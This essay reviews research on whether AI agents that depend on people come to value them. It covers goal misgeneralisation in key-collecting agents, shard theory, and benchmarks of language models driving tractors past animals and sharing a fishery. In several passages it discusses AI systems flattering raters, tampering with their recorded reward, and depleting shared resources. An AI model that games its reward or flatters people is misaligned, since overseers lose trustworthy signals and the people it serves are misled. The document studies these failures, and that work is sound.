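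In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Training discounted a reward by 0.1 per cent for each step it took to arrive, so a 100-step detour to pick up useless keys would make the last chest worth about 10 per cent less. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner.

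Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it encountered them more often than rewards, and collecting them nearly always helped it earn rewards in training. They make a similar point about evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

Saying that this agent came to value keys for their own sake may credit it with too much. It had no memory and chose each move from the picture on the screen. An agent that chases the keys in the display may have learned only to head for anything that looks like a key. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might also explain what their agents did.

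Even if the agent did value keys, it valued having them, as the miser values having coins. Nothing in the game corresponds to a key faring well. An AI that came to treat people this way might gather many more than it needed. That would protect people from being replaced, but it would not make the AI treat them well.

### What later experiments changed

More varied training can prevent this kind of mistake. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where there was always a coin. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it. But when 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the test.

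Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved when such mistakes are possible. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and one training maze in 100 has spare keys. An agent that chases keys in every maze falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible score on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of that score, it may never learn to stop chasing spare keys. Their remedy is to keep training the agent on the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score (here, those with spare keys). They proved that an ideal version of this method keeps the agent close to the best possible score in any maze. The versions they could run helped but sometimes failed.

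This helps developers but weakens the argument from dependence. If an AI learned to look after people only because it needed their help to earn rewards, a few training tasks in which their help was useless might teach it to stop. Developers could prevent this by rewarding the AI for looking after people in those tasks too. But then the care would come from the developers' choice of reward, and the AI could have learned it without ever relying on people.

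Language models have also learned about keys from the text people write. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key, it collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. The model therefore had some tendency to collect useless keys, but mostly ignored them if they were out of its way. The researchers explained the rules to the model and did not train it on the mazes, so the results don't show whether rewards could have made it value keys for themselves.

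*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how well a learned value survives more training. Brown and Young trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a blue ring, and then trained copies of them to find another, such as a red cross. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. The agents kept some of their preference for the colour and shape of the first object, even when neither had anything to do with the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new features.

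Early attachments may therefore be hard to remove, at least in small agents that chase coloured shapes. In language models, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) finds that compassion instilled partway through training weakens with later training, and how much depends on the subject.

### Shard theory and the narrow target

Pope, Turner and colleagues are more hopeful about values learned in this way in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of online essays. Turner's research group at the time, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the idea in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations, in this case around friends.

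One of the essays argues that reward shapes what an agent wants without necessarily becoming what it wants. A man with a strong friendship shard wants his friends, and would refuse a drug that gave him the same pleasure without them. He may also turn down a job abroad because he expects to lose touch with them. An AI that acquired a shard of this kind for people early on would likewise have a reason to resist later changes that would weaken the shard. The resistance that stops a finished AI from coming to care about people could then help preserve that care in an AI that already had it.

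The theory also gives a reason to think such values can be benign. Nobody wrote down a precise goal for children, yet most grow up to care about other people. An AI that was often rewarded for helping people might likewise come to want them to do well.

But the friend's smile is rewarding before any shard forms, presumably because of the brains people are born with. This looks like the sympathy that McDougall thought was there all along. An AI's developers decide what earns it a reward. If they reward only finished work, people's smiles will matter to the AI only as far as they help get the work done.

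In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI's means might become part of its ends. It might end up with something like curiosity or a wish to conserve nature. They doubt that this would do people much good, for two main reasons.

An AI's other preferences would distort any care it had for people. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

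Second, even a simple preference can be interpreted in many ways. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. They also doubt that an accidental preference would survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

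Their examples are hardly predictions, as they say, and some of these futures are much worse than others. Most people would surely choose the values of the 2020s over extinction. Care also doesn't have to be precise if it means leaving others alone, as it did for whales. But an AI that was remaking the Earth for other purposes would affect people whatever it did, so to care for them well it would have to know in some detail what was good for them. The disagreement is partly about how much an AI would change the world, not only what it would care about.

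### People, approval and the signal

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. A model in training therefore relies directly on people for these ratings. If this reliance makes the model value something, it could value the people, their approval or the signal that records the approval.

In training, the model usually helps someone, who is pleased and presses a button, and the computer records a higher score. But the model could also get a higher score by flattering someone who would have been better off with the truth, or by learning to change the recorded score itself. An AI that valued people would avoid both. An AI that valued approval would flatter, and might prefer people who were easy to please. An AI that valued the score would need nobody once it controlled the computer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats such tampering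 with the reward as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fitted its training but later turns out to be wrong.

It is hard to predict which of the three a model would come to value. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour. Brown and Young's agents also navigated mazes, but they were guided more by shape than by colour. If researchers can't easily tell whether an agent is pursuing yellow things or lines, they will find it even harder to tell whether one is pursuing happy people or high ratings.

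People's choices can also mislead an AI about what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she loves vegetables. Common methods of learning from choices make this mistake because people choose things partly for their expected results.

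Marklund and colleagues show that even a small confusion of this kind can do great harm. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant one with a reward of −1, and reaches a rewarding goal before returning to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the agent has learned to value the unpleasant state at +1, because people keep choosing to go through it. It then calculates that a round trip gives 21/102, or about 0.21 a step, while staying in the unpleasant state gives 1 a step. So it stays there, and the person it is supposed to serve loses 1 at every step forever.

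Here a means has become an end, and nobody benefits. The example has only three states, and Marklund and colleagues leave open how widely the result applies. They expect problems wherever the best things are rare and a step towards them requires a sacrifice but is easy to repeat.

### How language models weigh animals

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether language models treat useful animals better than useless ones. It put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. The tractors had fuel to spare. A tractor lost 10 units if it hit a rock, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the models evidently understood the controls.

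One set of instructions told the models that their score included morality, without explaining what that meant, and another left morality out. The table shows how often each model drove over what was in its way.

| Model | Animals, with morality in the score | Hay bales, with morality in the score | Animals, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
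| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Half of the animals were farm animals, such as pigs and chickens, and half were wild, such as boars and opossums. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no preference, all nine would differ in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. Brazilek and colleagues think this is partly because farm animals are worth money to farmers.

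The hay bales are evidence against a purely economic explanation. They belong to the farm too, yet several models flattened over 90 per cent of them while sparing nearly all the animals. Value to the farmer may explain why models spared pigs more often than boars, but not why these models spared so many opossums.

An earlier study, *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite preference. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied 59 per cent of the time on average when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but refused 95 per cent of the time when they were cats, dogs or dolphins. In another test, 17 models judged 1,003 statements that belittled animals or took their use for granted. They called only 28 per cent of those about meat morally wrong, compared with 49 per cent of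 those about fur.

The two studies may differ because they used different animals, and a dog is not much like an opossum. But their results may also be compatible. A farmer would be annoyed to run over his own pig but would still send it to slaughter, because the accident wastes the pig and slaughter is what he keeps it for. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have picked up both attitudes, in which case an animal's usefulness would protect it from being wasted but not from being used.

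The regard that models showed for animals in *HarvestBench* was also fragile. The share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17 per cent when swerving used 1 unit of fuel to 39 per cent when it used 8. Its usual rate would have been about 3 per cent instead of 18 without four lines of instructions that explained how the tractor worked and never mentioned animals. Turning off step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5 per cent to 94 per cent.

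The researchers also told two of the models that their treatment of animals counted towards the score. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and Haiku 4.5's from 7.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The models may have cared only about the score, or they may have taken the new instruction as a sign that the people in charge wanted the animals spared. Brazilek and colleagues could not settle this from what the models wrote. In its reasoning, Haiku described a pig as a living creature when morality was part of the score, and as "just an obstacle" when it wasn't.

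### Sharing a fishery

Unlike the tractor drivers, who did not need the animals, the language models that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested in *Cooperate or Collapse* depend on a living stock. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each copy privately chooses how much to catch, then sees what the others took and discusses it with them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses.

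Five agents who take 10 tons each leave 50, which grow back to 100, so they can do this every month. Each would catch 120 tons over the 12 months of the game. If they take 20 tons each in the first month, they empty the lake.

Many of the models did that, or the equivalent in two similar games about a pasture and a river. Llama-3-70B never lasted beyond the first month. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison did not reach the twelfth month in any of their 15 runs. GPT-4o did best, reaching it in eight of its 15 runs. When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate dropped from 53 per cent to 33 per cent.

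Clark's case for liquidating a slow-growing stock doesn't apply here, because the fish could double every month and the agents had nothing else to invest in. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they didn't work out the long-term effects of their catch. The models did better with a prompt about what would happen if everyone overfished. But the prompt, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes, also included the largest catch the lake could sustain, so the models no longer had to work that limit out.

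Later versions of the game suggest that a lack of foresight isn't the only problem. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money close to its maximum, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could propose rules, vote on them and fine those who overfished. This made the whole group 22.5 percentage points more likely to survive when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when there were too few to feed all five.

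Some of this work uses fairly old models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, which came out in August 2026, ran the fishery with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, among others. A stronger model might manage the lake easily, but its restraint would not show that it cared about the fish, since an agent that wanted only the largest catch over the year would conserve them too. A simple test would be to tell the agents that the twelfth month is the last and see how many fish they leave.

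### An experiment with a substitute

None of these experiments removes an agent's need for another being and then requires the agent to give something up to protect it. Researchers could do this by changing the game of keys and chests. Instead of keys, the agent would have a partner who opens chests for it. Water would sometimes flood the part of the maze where the partner stood, and the agent could spend ten steps closing a gate to save the partner. The agent would earn rewards only for open chests, but it would learn to close the gate because a drowned partner can't open them.

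After training, the researchers would fix the weights and give the agent a master key that opens every chest. Once they had checked that it used the key, and so no longer needed the partner, they would flood the maze again. They would need to compare it with agents that had trained beside a partner who did nothing useful. If agents that had relied on their partner closed the gate in 60 per cent of floods and the others did so in 5 per cent, that reliance would have made the difference. If closing the gate took 20 or 40 steps instead of ten, the researchers could see how much the agent was willing to give up.

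The agent might still close the gate only out of habit, as the other agent chased useless keys. To find out, the researchers could replace the flood with a fire, which the agent would have to stop by doing something other than closing the gate. They could also add an injury that hurt the partner without slowing its work. An agent that only kept its partner in working order would ignore the injury, as a driver ignores a scratch on the car.

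A small maze agent may be unable to represent how well another being is doing, so a more capable AI might pass these tests even if the maze agent failed them. Language models would be better subjects in this respect, but they have already learned from people's writing that partners deserve protection. Researchers would therefore have to test the same model before and after it came to rely on the partner, and count only the change in its results.

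The last step would be to resume training with the master key available in some mazes. The experiments with coins suggest that this would quickly weaken whatever protection had survived, perhaps even if only 2 per cent of the mazes had one. Brown and Young's results, though, suggest that some of the protection might last.
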